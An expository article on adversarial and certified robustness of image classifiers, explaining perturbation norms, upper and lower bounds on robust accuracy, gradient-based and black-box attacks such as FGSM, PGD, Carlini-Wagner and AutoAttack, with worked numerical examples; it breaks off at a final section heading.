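# Adversarial and certified robustness of image classifiers to small pixel perturbations

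## What a claim of pixel-level robustness says

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. It receives the picture as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. Researchers usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1. Image files commonly allow only 256 values for each number, so the smallest step, one grey level, is 1/255 after rescaling. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the coefficients in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of labelled pictures. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest logit.

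Adversarial robustness is a classifier's resistance to tiny changes in pixel values that are chosen to make it return a wrong label. Often a person would not notice these changes. Developers mostly judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly, but a classifier with excellent clean accuracy can still be seriously vulnerable to such changes.

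### How the weakness came to light

The problem predates the success of neural networks on images. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied spam filters, as Lowd and Meek did soon afterwards. A few well-chosen wording changes got an email past a linear filter and left it readable.

Attacks on images followed in 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, online copy dated 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 100 images of handwritten 3s and 7s. They then altered a correctly labelled 3 in small steps, each in the direction that lowered the classifier's score for "3" fastest, and capped the total change over all 784 pixels at 5,000 grey levels. The classifier eventually labelled the image a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. The paper's practical target was malware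 in PDF files, where adding five to ten keywords to a malicious file was almost always enough to get it past a linear detector.

In the same year Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They made barely visible changes to randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, had labelled correctly. AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they compared such changes with random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a network still labelled about half of them correctly. Changes chosen for that network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size, so testing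 with random noise will miss the problem almost entirely.

### The definition

Take an image x with d pixel values, and a network that gives it the correct label c. An adversarial example for x is an image z that meets three conditions:

- the network's highest logit at z belongs to some class other than c;
- z lies within distance ε of x, that is, ‖z − x‖ₚ ≤ ε;
- every value in z lies between 0 and 1, so that z is still a picture.

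The network is robust at x if no such z exists. Croce and Hein (2020) use this definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some papers drop the requirement that the network label x correctly, and count any z that the network labels differently from x.

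*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) uses a term from software and hardware verification and calls this property local, meaning that it concerns the surroundings of one given image. Researchers measure the robustness of a whole network by its robust accuracy, the share of test images for which it returns the correct label at every allowed z. Since z = x is always allowed, an image that the network misclassifies without any modification counts as a failure, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

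The number ε is the perturbation budget, and it has no meaning until one picks a way of measuring distance, a norm. Write δ for the change z − x. Three norms cover nearly all of the literature:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|;
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²);
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|, the measure that Biggio and Corona's team capped at 5,000 grey levels.

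Most published results use a handful of standard settings.

| Dataset | Images | Norm | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28, grey | ℓ∞ | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs, 32 × 32, ten classes | ℓ∞ | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same | ℓ2 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | larger colour photographs, 1,000 classes | ℓ∞ | 4/255 |

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) also uses these CIFAR-10 and ImageNet values for its public leaderboard of robust networks. The values come from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same everywhere within the budget. The MNIST value is much larger, at more than 76 grey levels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used 0.25, justified a large budget on the grounds that an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink and that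 people read the altered digits without difficulty.

Each of the two CIFAR-10 settings allows changes that the other forbids, so neither is simply the stricter test. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by half its range if the others stay unchanged, or change all 3,072 by about 2.3 grey levels each. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids the first change but allows all 3,072 values to change by 8 grey levels at once.

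### A classifier that one can solve exactly

There is a formula for the smallest change that flips a linear classifier's label, though none is known for deep networks. The formula explains much of why imperceptible changes to an image can change the label.

Let the classifier compute f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b and choose between two classes by the sign of f(x). A change δ shifts the score by w₁δ₁ + … + w_d δ_d. Suppose f(x) is positive and the attacker may move each value by at most ε. The best attack is to move every value by the full ε, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative. The score then falls by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which is ε‖w‖₁, so the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary between the classes is

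|f(x)| / ‖w‖₁.

If the budget is in ℓ2, the attacker should head straight for the boundary, and the distance is the textbook distance from a point to a plane,

|f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives both expressions and a version for several classes. That version computes the same ratio for each wrong class, using the gap between its logit and the correct class's logit and the difference between their weights, then takes the smallest. The formulas leave out the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values. A black pixel cannot get darker, so the true distance can be greater for images that are largely pure black and white.

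For example, suppose a CIFAR-sized input has 3,072 values, none of them close to 0 or 1, every weight has size 0.01, and f(x) = 0.5. Then ‖w‖₁ = 30.72, and the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the decision boundary is 0.5/30.72 ≈ 0.0163, or about 4.15/255. For ℓ2, ‖w‖₂ = 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.554, and the distance is about 0.90. At this image, the classifier therefore fails the usual ℓ∞ test at 8/255 but passes the usual ℓ2 test at 0.5. The claim that it "withstands small perturbations" would be right or wrong depending on which norm the reader had in mind.

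No single pixel does much here. Moving one value by 4.15 grey levels shifts the score by about 0.00016, against a margin of 0.5. The attack works because 3,072 such shifts all push the same way. If the weights and the margin stay the same while the picture gets bigger, the required change per pixel shrinks in proportion to the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Smallest ℓ∞ change | Smallest ℓ2 change |
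|---|---|---|
| 784 (28 × 28, grey) | 16.3/255 | 1.79 |
| 3,072 (32 × 32, colour) | 4.15/255 | 0.90 |
| 150,528 (224 × 224, colour) | 0.085/255 | 0.13 |

In the last row, the change is less than a tenth of a grey level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. The classifier would still be vulnerable, because changing 12,750 of the 150,528 values by one whole level each has the same effect.

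Random noise has a much smaller effect than the attack. If each of the 3,072 values moves up or down by 4.15 levels with equal probability, the shifts mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.009, some 55 times less than in the attack. The results Szegedy's team got with noisy digits fit this pattern.

Goodfellow and colleagues made this the centre of their explanation of adversarial examples. Their clearest demonstration used logistic regression, a linear model, to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unmodified digits, and 99% after an ℓ∞ change of 0.25 in the worst direction. The argument is weaker for deep networks. Goodfellow's team reasoned that common designs behave nearly linearly because that makes them easy to train, and cited the success of attacks built on a linear approximation as support. The table above also generously assumes that the weights and margin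 stay the same as the number of inputs grows, but training may well make the weights smaller. The calculation does show that adversarial examples don't require any exotic feature of neural networks, because they can arise from a weighted sum over enough inputs.

### Bounds from above and from below

One can compute robust accuracy exactly for a linear classifier by applying the formula to each test image, but this is generally infeasible for a neural network. Croce and colleagues note that for norm budgets the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method keeps its running time manageable on every such network as the size grows. Researchers therefore bound robust accuracy from above and below.

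An attack searches for adversarial examples. If it finds one, z, the classifier is not robust at that image, which anyone can confirm by running the network on z and checking the label. If it finds none, either none exists or the search missed one. The images still labelled correctly after the attack therefore include all the robust ones and perhaps some others, so their share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can only lower that bound.

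A proof works the other way round. It establishes by mathematical argument that the label is the same at every allowed z, including the ones nobody has tried. Images with a proof are certainly robust. Those without one may be robust too, and the method was simply too coarse or ran out of time. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that come with such a proof, is therefore a lower bound. In one line:

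certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

Attacks and proofs can give close bounds on a network's robust accuracy, as they do for an MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues (2020). Its clean accuracy is 98.38%, and Zhang's team reported 96.38% under attack at ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their fixed combination of four attacks, on the whole test set and got 93.96%. They also cite a verified lower bound of 93.32% for the same network. The true robust accuracy therefore lies within a gap of 0.64 points, or 64 images out of 10,000 if the proof covered the same test set. The gap was 3.06 points before AutoAttack found adversarial examples that the original attack had missed.

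This case is favourable because Zhang's team trained the network specifically to make proofs succeed, and because MNIST is easy. According to Croce and colleagues, certified robustness is often well below true robustness, especially for networks not trained for certification. Their leaderboard therefore lists only upper bounds. A single robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a lower or an upper bound.

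### What the claim has to spell out

The budget is one part of a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker that Carlini and colleagues divide into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to produce any wrong label or a specific one, which is harder. The capabilities are usually specified by a norm and an ε. A white-box attack uses the network's weights and gradients (the rates at which its outputs change with each pixel value), while a black-box attack uses only the outputs.

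Researchers normally assume the white-box case, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. Resistance to an attacker with full knowledge implies resistance to one who knows less, but not the reverse. Secrecy also offers limited protection, because images altered to mislead one network can also mislead another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data, then altered test images to mislead the first and enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1. The second network had an error rate of 43% on these images, compared with 2.7% on images with random noise of the same strength.

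Researchers measure changes with norms partly for convenience, even though few kinds of real change to a picture form a ball around it in pixel space. Two numbers, p and ε, describe the whole set of allowed changes, so results from different groups are comparable. The set also has a simple shape, which makes verification easier, and for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ a simple formula gives the nearest allowed point when an attack exceeds the budget. Carlini and colleagues give a more substantive reason. They call the norm-bounded model highly limited and accept that robustness under it does not imply robustness to more realistic changes, but they think a network that is not robust under it will almost certainly fail under those changes too.

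They also insist that a claim be falsifiable. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful ℓ∞ attack whose changes exceed that ℓ2 limit may be useful to know about, but it does not refute the claim. A claim is falsifiable only if it specifies the dataset, the norm, ε, the attacker's knowledge, the test images, and the attack or proof method behind the figure.

An ImageNet network by Engstrom and colleagues (2019) is a useful example. It correctly labels 63.4% of 1,000 unaltered images from the validation set. Croce and Hein found that this fell to 27.6% when AutoAttack, with full access to the network, could make ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. The network's robust accuracy on those images is therefore at most 27.6%. If the images are treated as a random sample of ImageNet pictures, the figure also has a sampling margin of nearly 3 points either way. The original paper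 reported 33.38% for the same network and limit, using a different attack and possibly a different sample.

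## Searching for adversarial images with gradients

A tester who wants to break a CIFAR-10 classifier within a budget can't try every allowed picture. Moving each of the 3,072 values up or down by the full ε already gives 2^3,072 combinations. Attacks on neural networks therefore treat the search as an optimisation problem. The tester picks a loss L(z), a number that grows as the network's output at z gets worse for the correct class c, and then tries to

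maximise L(z), subject to ‖z − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

Attacks usually use the cross-entropy loss, −log p_c, where p_c is the probability that the network gives the correct class. The softmax function computes this probability from the logits s₁, …, s_K as p_c = e^(s_c) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)). Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Both compute gradients by backpropagation.

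### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Close to x, the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d,

where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with value i. As with a linear classifier's score, the best ℓ∞ attack moves every value by the full ε, here in the direction that raises the loss. The attack picture is therefore

z = x + ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single gradient calculation, after which the tester clips any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

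FGSM finds the best ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier with two classes. If the correct class is the one with a positive score f(x), the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−f(x))), and its gradient is −w times a positive number. FGSM therefore moves every value against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score as much as possible within the ℓ∞ limit. The attack is still the best one after clipping, because each value contributes to the score separately.

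In a deep network, the gradient at x describes the loss only near x, and a perturbation of size ε may go well outside that region. The linear approximation is still often accurate enough to find images that an undefended network misclassifies. Goodfellow's team raised one network's error rate on MNIST digits from 0.94% to 89.4% by perturbing the digits with ε = 0.25.

It is less clear how linear such networks are. Many networks divide the space of images into linear regions, within which the outputs are exactly linear in the pixels. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the network is significantly less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. However, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found that the wrong class's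 logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to an adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 over the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two findings are compatible, since a line with many small kinks can still be nearly straight.

The limits of a single step are clearer at larger budgets. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites results by Kurakin and colleagues in which FGSM produced an error rate of 63–69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels. Every image allowed at 2 levels is also allowed at 32, along with vastly more, so the nearly constant error rate suggests that FGSM searched the larger set poorly.

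### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin's team had already done this when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start at x, or at a random allowed point near it.
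2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back onto the allowed set: clip each value to between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, then to between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If the network still returns the correct label, restart from a new random point.

For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length α. If the total change δ is then longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to εδ/‖δ‖₂.

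A picture with only two pixels is enough to see the difference from FGSM. Let the left pixel be a = 0.50 and the right pixel b = 0.05, with ε = 0.10. Take as the loss the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's, so that the label is wrong once the loss is above zero, and suppose that it equals

u = −0.3 + 4(a − 0.5) − (b − 0.05) + 50(a − 0.5)(b − 0.05).

Its gradient is 4 + 50(b − 0.05) for the left pixel and −1 + 50(a − 0.5) for the right one. At the original picture, the gradient is (4, −1), so FGSM brightens the left pixel by 0.10 and darkens the right one by 0.10. This gives (0.60, −0.05), which is clipped to (0.60, 0). The attack fails because u = −0.10 at that point.

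PGD with α = 0.06 starts from the original picture, and its first step leads to (0.56, −0.01). Both values are within 0.10 of where they started, but no pixel can be darker than 0, so the projection returns (0.56, 0). The gradient there is (1.5, 2). Now that the left pixel is brighter, brightening the right one helps the attack too. The next step leads to (0.62, 0.06), and the projection cuts the left pixel back to 0.60.

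| | Picture | u |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.50, 0.05) | −0.30 |
| FGSM | (0.60, 0) | −0.10 |
| PGD, step 1 | (0.56, 0) | −0.16 |
| PGD, step 2 | (0.60, 0.06) | +0.14 |

PGD found an adversarial example in two steps. FGSM missed it because it used only the gradient at the original image, which was no longer accurate once the left pixel's value had changed.

The gap can also be large on real networks. Mądry's team trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples generated during training, a defence called adversarial training. At a budget of 8 grey levels, 56.1% of the test images were still classified correctly under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

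PGD climbs to a local maximum, a point from which no small move raises the loss, but this may not be the highest loss in the allowed set. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. From these experiments on their own networks, they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist.

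### Looking for the smallest change

Another family of attacks has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the distance formula for linear classifiers over and over. As the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) sets it out for two classes, each round replaces the network's score f by its linear approximation at the current point and jumps to where that approximation is zero:

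δ = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂².

If the label hasn't changed, the next round starts from the new point. With more than two classes, each round moves the image toward the nearest of the approximated boundaries.

On the two-pixel picture, with f = −u, DeepFool takes two rounds and stops at about (0.583, 0.042), an ℓ2 distance of 0.083 from the original. The nearest point on the true boundary, at about (0.562, 0.075), is 0.067 from the original. DeepFool is quick, but the distance it returns is an upper bound on the smallest change, and here it is about a quarter too large.

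The attack by Carlini and Wagner is slower and more thorough. It picks a wrong class t as a target and minimises

‖δ‖₂² + λ · f(x + δ), where f = max(largest other logit − logit of t, −κ).

With κ = 0, f drops to zero as soon as t has the highest logit. After that, only the distance term affects the search, which moves the image back towards x until it is about to lose the label t. A larger κ requires t's logit to exceed the others by a margin, which produces a bigger change to the image but a more confident mistake. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes it as ½(tanh wᵢ + 1) and searches over wᵢ, which can be any real number.

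The constant λ needs tuning for every image. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with λ below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest λ that works. When they compared versions of the attack, they used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps each, for a total of 200,000 steps per image and target.

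They also tried seven losses. With random targets on MNIST, the difference of logits always succeeded, at an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but at an average distance of 4.35, and the same difference computed from probabilities instead of logits succeeded only 44% of the time. They explain the cross-entropy result by its gradient, which is minute at the original image and grows about half a million times on the way to the nearest adversarial example, so no single λ can balance the loss against the distance. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found a similar effect on two small CIFAR-10 networks. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with logits, but 88.62% and 93.41% of the time with a loss computed after the softmax.

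Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image. They counted only images that an ordinary file can store, so they rounded each pixel value to a whole grey level. Where rounding undid the attack, they changed one value at a time to restore it.

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD directly tests a claim that a network is robust at ε = 8/255. Any misclassified image within the budget counts as a success, so the attack doesn't need to shrink the change further. A minimum-norm attack is better if nobody has settled on a budget, or if the tester wants to see how accuracy falls as the budget grows. One run gives a distance for each image, and the attack counts as successful on that image at every ε from that distance upwards.

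Averages of such distances can mislead. Suppose the smallest changes that cause misclassification for five images are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 2.0. The average is 0.72, which is above a budget of 0.5, yet the classifier fails on three of the five images at that budget.

### Attacks without the network's gradients

All these methods are white-box attacks. Black-box attacks make do with less, and they differ in what they need.

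A score-based attack needs the logits or probabilities for any image it submits. It could estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each pixel value slightly and measuring the loss, but that takes 6,144 queries per gradient for a CIFAR-10 image. Random search, which repeatedly proposes a change and keeps it if the loss rises, needs fewer queries. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, works this way with at most 5,000 queries per image. It can also outperform a gradient-based attack. On an MNIST network from Mądry's team, Croce and Hein reduced accuracy to 88.56% with Square Attack, compared with 89.40% for five restarts of a refined PGD.

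If the attacker can see only the network's predicted label, a decision-based attack can start from any picture that gets a wrong label and work back towards x. Ten steps of bisection along the line between the two pictures locate a change of label to within about a thousandth of the line's length. The attack then tries small moves that bring the picture closer to x and keeps those that leave the label wrong. This minimum-norm search is usually slow because each query returns only a label.

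A transfer attack searches for adversarial images without querying the target. The tester runs a white-box attack on another network trained for the same task and submits the resulting images to the target. Carlini and Wagner note that if no such network is available, black-box access to the target is enough to train a substitute. They also suggest a larger κ for transfer attacks, since images that one network misclassifies with high confidence are more likely to fool another.

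Accuracy on transferred images depends heavily on the network used to make them. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of unmodified images correctly, and 50.0% under seven steps of white-box PGD. When the same attack was run on a separately trained copy and the images were transferred, accuracy was 64.2%. With a copy that had ordinary training, it was 86.0%. A high score against transferred images may therefore only mean that the tester chose an unsuitable source network.

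### The settings that change a PGD result

Two groups can run "PGD at 8/255" on the same network and get quite different results, because the name doesn't specify the number of steps, the number of restarts, the step size or the loss.

More steps and more restarts both strengthen the attack, up to a point. On their adversarially trained MNIST network, Mądry's team measured 93.2% accuracy under one run of 40 steps and 91.8% under one run of 100. With 20 restarts, the figures were 90.4% and 89.3%. Extra restarts can't raise measured accuracy, since an image counts as broken if any run succeeds. Qin and colleagues (2019) used a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, up to 36,000 steps per image, and reported 52.81% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network on which AutoAttack later got 52.84%.

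But extra steps don't make up for a badly chosen step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. At every size, the loss levelled off below the value their method reached. They also tested many published networks with 100 steps and five restarts, changing only the step size. The results below, all with cross-entropy, are for CIFAR-10 networks by Mądry and colleagues, Pang and colleagues (2019), Mustafa and colleagues (2019), and Wang and Zhang (2019).

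| Network | ε | Accuracy, α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| Pang and colleagues | 0.02 | 7.27% | 5.96% | 17.23% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 8/255 | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |
| Wang and Zhang | 8/255 | 69.63% | 69.10% | 61.03% |

A hundred steps of ε/10 add up to 10ε, five times the full width of each pixel's allowed range. The small steps could therefore reach any allowed image on Mustafa's network, but the attack failed on nearly four times as many images with them as with the largest step. The largest step was the worst choice for Pang's network, so no fixed step size suits every case. A step of 2ε moves each pixel value to one end of its range, which makes PGD closer to a guided random search. Croce and Hein suspect that this helps when a defence has distorted the loss so much that following it uphill in small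 steps doesn't work. Their Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the run, so users don't have to choose a fixed one.

The choice of loss can matter even more. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by 1 − p_c. If the correct logit leads by 110, that factor is about 10⁻⁴⁸, too small for the single-precision arithmetic that networks typically use. The computer rounds the gradient to zero, so its sign is also zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged. This is a simple case of gradient masking, where gradients become useless to an attack although adversarial examples still exist.

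Croce and Hein found almost exactly this in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), which has a clean accuracy of 81.30%. PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only to 78.94% at all three step sizes, but PGD with the logit difference and α = ε/4 lowered it to 40.28%. Dividing the network's logits by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted label, also made the cross-entropy attack far more effective.

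Across 43 networks with ℓ∞ defences, the best fixed PGD setting left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the logit difference. The logit difference was stronger on average, but on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's team it left 45.82% at α = ε/4, a percentage point more than cross-entropy. It therefore makes sense to run both attacks and count an image as broken if either succeeds.

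## Running AutoAttack and reading its results

The result of a PGD test depends on the step size, the loss and the number of restarts, and the people who built the defence often choose these settings. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove that choice by running four attacks with the same settings for every network and dataset.

| Attack | Uses | Searches for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
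| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | gradients | any wrong label within ε | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | gradients | one chosen wrong label within ε | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | gradients | the smallest change that gives one chosen wrong label | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | logits only | any wrong label within ε | up to 5,000 queries |

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, because a single adversarial example shows that the classifier is not robust on that image. Averaging the four results would make no sense.

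The combined accuracy can also be lower than the lowest from any single attack, because different attacks break different images. On a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang (2019), the four attacks on their own left accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, in the order of the table, and together they left 29.35%. FAB was the strongest single attack, but of the 10,000 test images, it failed to break 184 that at least one of the others broke.

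AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and drops each image once an attack succeeds on it. An image that resists every attack requires 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries, while one that the first attack breaks requires at most 100 steps, so robust networks take the longest to test.

### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Auto-PGD starts with a very large step and halves it when progress stalls. The step size is η here, because Croce and Hein use α for the weight given to the newest step. For an ℓ∞ budget, with g as the gradient of the loss at the current image xₖ and P as the projection onto the allowed set, each update has two parts:

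z = P(xₖ + η · sign(g))

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α(z − xₖ) + (1 − α)(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)), with α = 0.75.

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second line adds momentum by combining three quarters of that step with a quarter of the previous move.

Auto-PGD's first step size is 2ε, the full width of each pixel's allowed range. Suppose a pixel has grey level 100 and the budget is 8 levels, so it can range from 92 to 108. If the gradient is positive, the first step takes the pixel to 116 and the projection brings it back to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, plain PGD with the same step size would move the pixel to 92, the other end of its range, while Auto-PGD moves it to 108 − 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 8 = 98.

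The algorithm reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. For a run of 100 steps they fall at 0, 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The first interval is 22 steps long, and each later one is 3 steps shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. At every checkpoint after the start, Auto-PGD halves η if either of these holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At step 22, this means 16 successes or fewer.
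2. The last checkpoint left η unchanged, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since then.

The second condition detects cycles. A search can raise the loss slightly on three of every four steps, lose those gains on the fourth, and keep satisfying the 75% rule indefinitely without making progress.

After halving the step size η, the search restarts from the image with the highest loss found so far. A run that halves η at each of the first seven opportunities goes from 2ε to ε/64, which is from 16 grey levels to an eighth of one at the usual CIFAR-10 setting of ε = 8/255. The large early steps let the search range over the whole allowed set before smaller steps refine the best image found.

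Auto-PGD is slightly stronger than PGD with a good fixed step size. Across the 43 networks with ℓ∞ defences, it reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 49.46% with the logit difference, each about a percentage point lower than with the best fixed setting. On 32 of the networks, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat all six versions of PGD that Croce and Hein tried. The exceptions were mainly networks with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε did better.

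### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Very large logits can disable an attack that uses cross-entropy, as they did on the network by Atzmon and colleagues. The difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, avoids this by dividing one logit difference by another, so that the scale cancels out:

DLR = −(s_c − largest other logit) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎).

Here s_c is the logit of the correct class, and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. DLR lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier's prediction is correct and is positive when it is wrong.

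Suppose a network outputs logits (5, 4, 1) for three classes, the first of which is correct. That class has probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 0.721, so the cross-entropy is −log 0.721 ≈ 0.327. The DLR loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. The same losses can be computed with the logits multiplied by 1,000.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4, 1) | 0.327 | −1 | −0.25 |
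| (5,000, 4,000, 1,000) | 0 after rounding | −1,000 | −0.25 |

The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the three logits. In the first row the weights are about −0.279, 0.265 and 0.013. In the second row they are about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or smaller and round to zero. DLR has the same value at every image as before, so its gradient is also the same.

The denominator also makes the loss depend on the third-largest logit. With logits (5, 4, 3.9), the correct class leads by the same margin as before, but DLR is about −0.91. The loss is therefore higher when one wrong class has almost caught up with the correct one and the rest are far behind, which is close to what an attack needs.

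AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes towards one chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −(s_c − s_t) / (s₍₁₎ − (s₍₃₎ + s₍₄₎)/2).

The denominator has to change because t may have the third-largest logit. With logits (5, 4, 1, 0) and the third class as target, the old denominator would give −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1, and the loss would stay at −1 while the ranking held. With the new denominator, the loss is −4/4.5 ≈ −0.89 and changes with the target's logit. The targeted formula needs at least four classes, and the untargeted one needs at least three.

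The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits at the original image. They cover every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. Any wrong label counts as a success, so a target only gives the search a different direction to try. Croce and Hein compared nine targets with five restarts of the untargeted attack, and the targeted version was stronger on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The largest difference was on a network by Kim and Wang (2020), whose accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. On MNIST the untargeted attack was mostly stronger than the targeted one, but Square Attack was stronger than both.

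### FAB and Square Attack

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) is a minimum-norm attack that makes a new linear approximation in each round, as DeepFool does. The targeted version approximates the gap between the correct class's logit and the target's, so the approximate boundary between the two classes is a plane. FAB projects onto this plane by finding the nearest point on it whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1.

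The two-pixel picture from the previous section shows the first projection. Its left pixel is 0.50, its right pixel is 0.05, and the gap is 0.30. Brightening the left pixel closes the gap by 4 per unit of change, and darkening the right pixel closes it by 1. If both could move freely, each would need to move by 0.30/(4 + 1) = 0.06. But the right pixel reaches black after moving 0.05, so the left one must move (0.30 − 0.05)/4 = 0.0625 to close the rest of the gap. The projected picture is (0.5625, 0).

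Later rounds repeat this from the new image and also pull the search back towards the original, so the distance keeps shrinking. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, so it avoids the rounding problem that stops cross-entropy from working. The untargeted version needs a gradient for every class in each round, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes.

Square Attack is a random search in which each proposal changes the pixels inside one square patch at a random position. The patch covers about 80% of the image at first and shrinks on a fixed schedule. AutoAttack uses the schedule meant for 10,000 queries but stops after 5,000, so it never tries the smallest patches.

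### What the 2020 re-evaluation found

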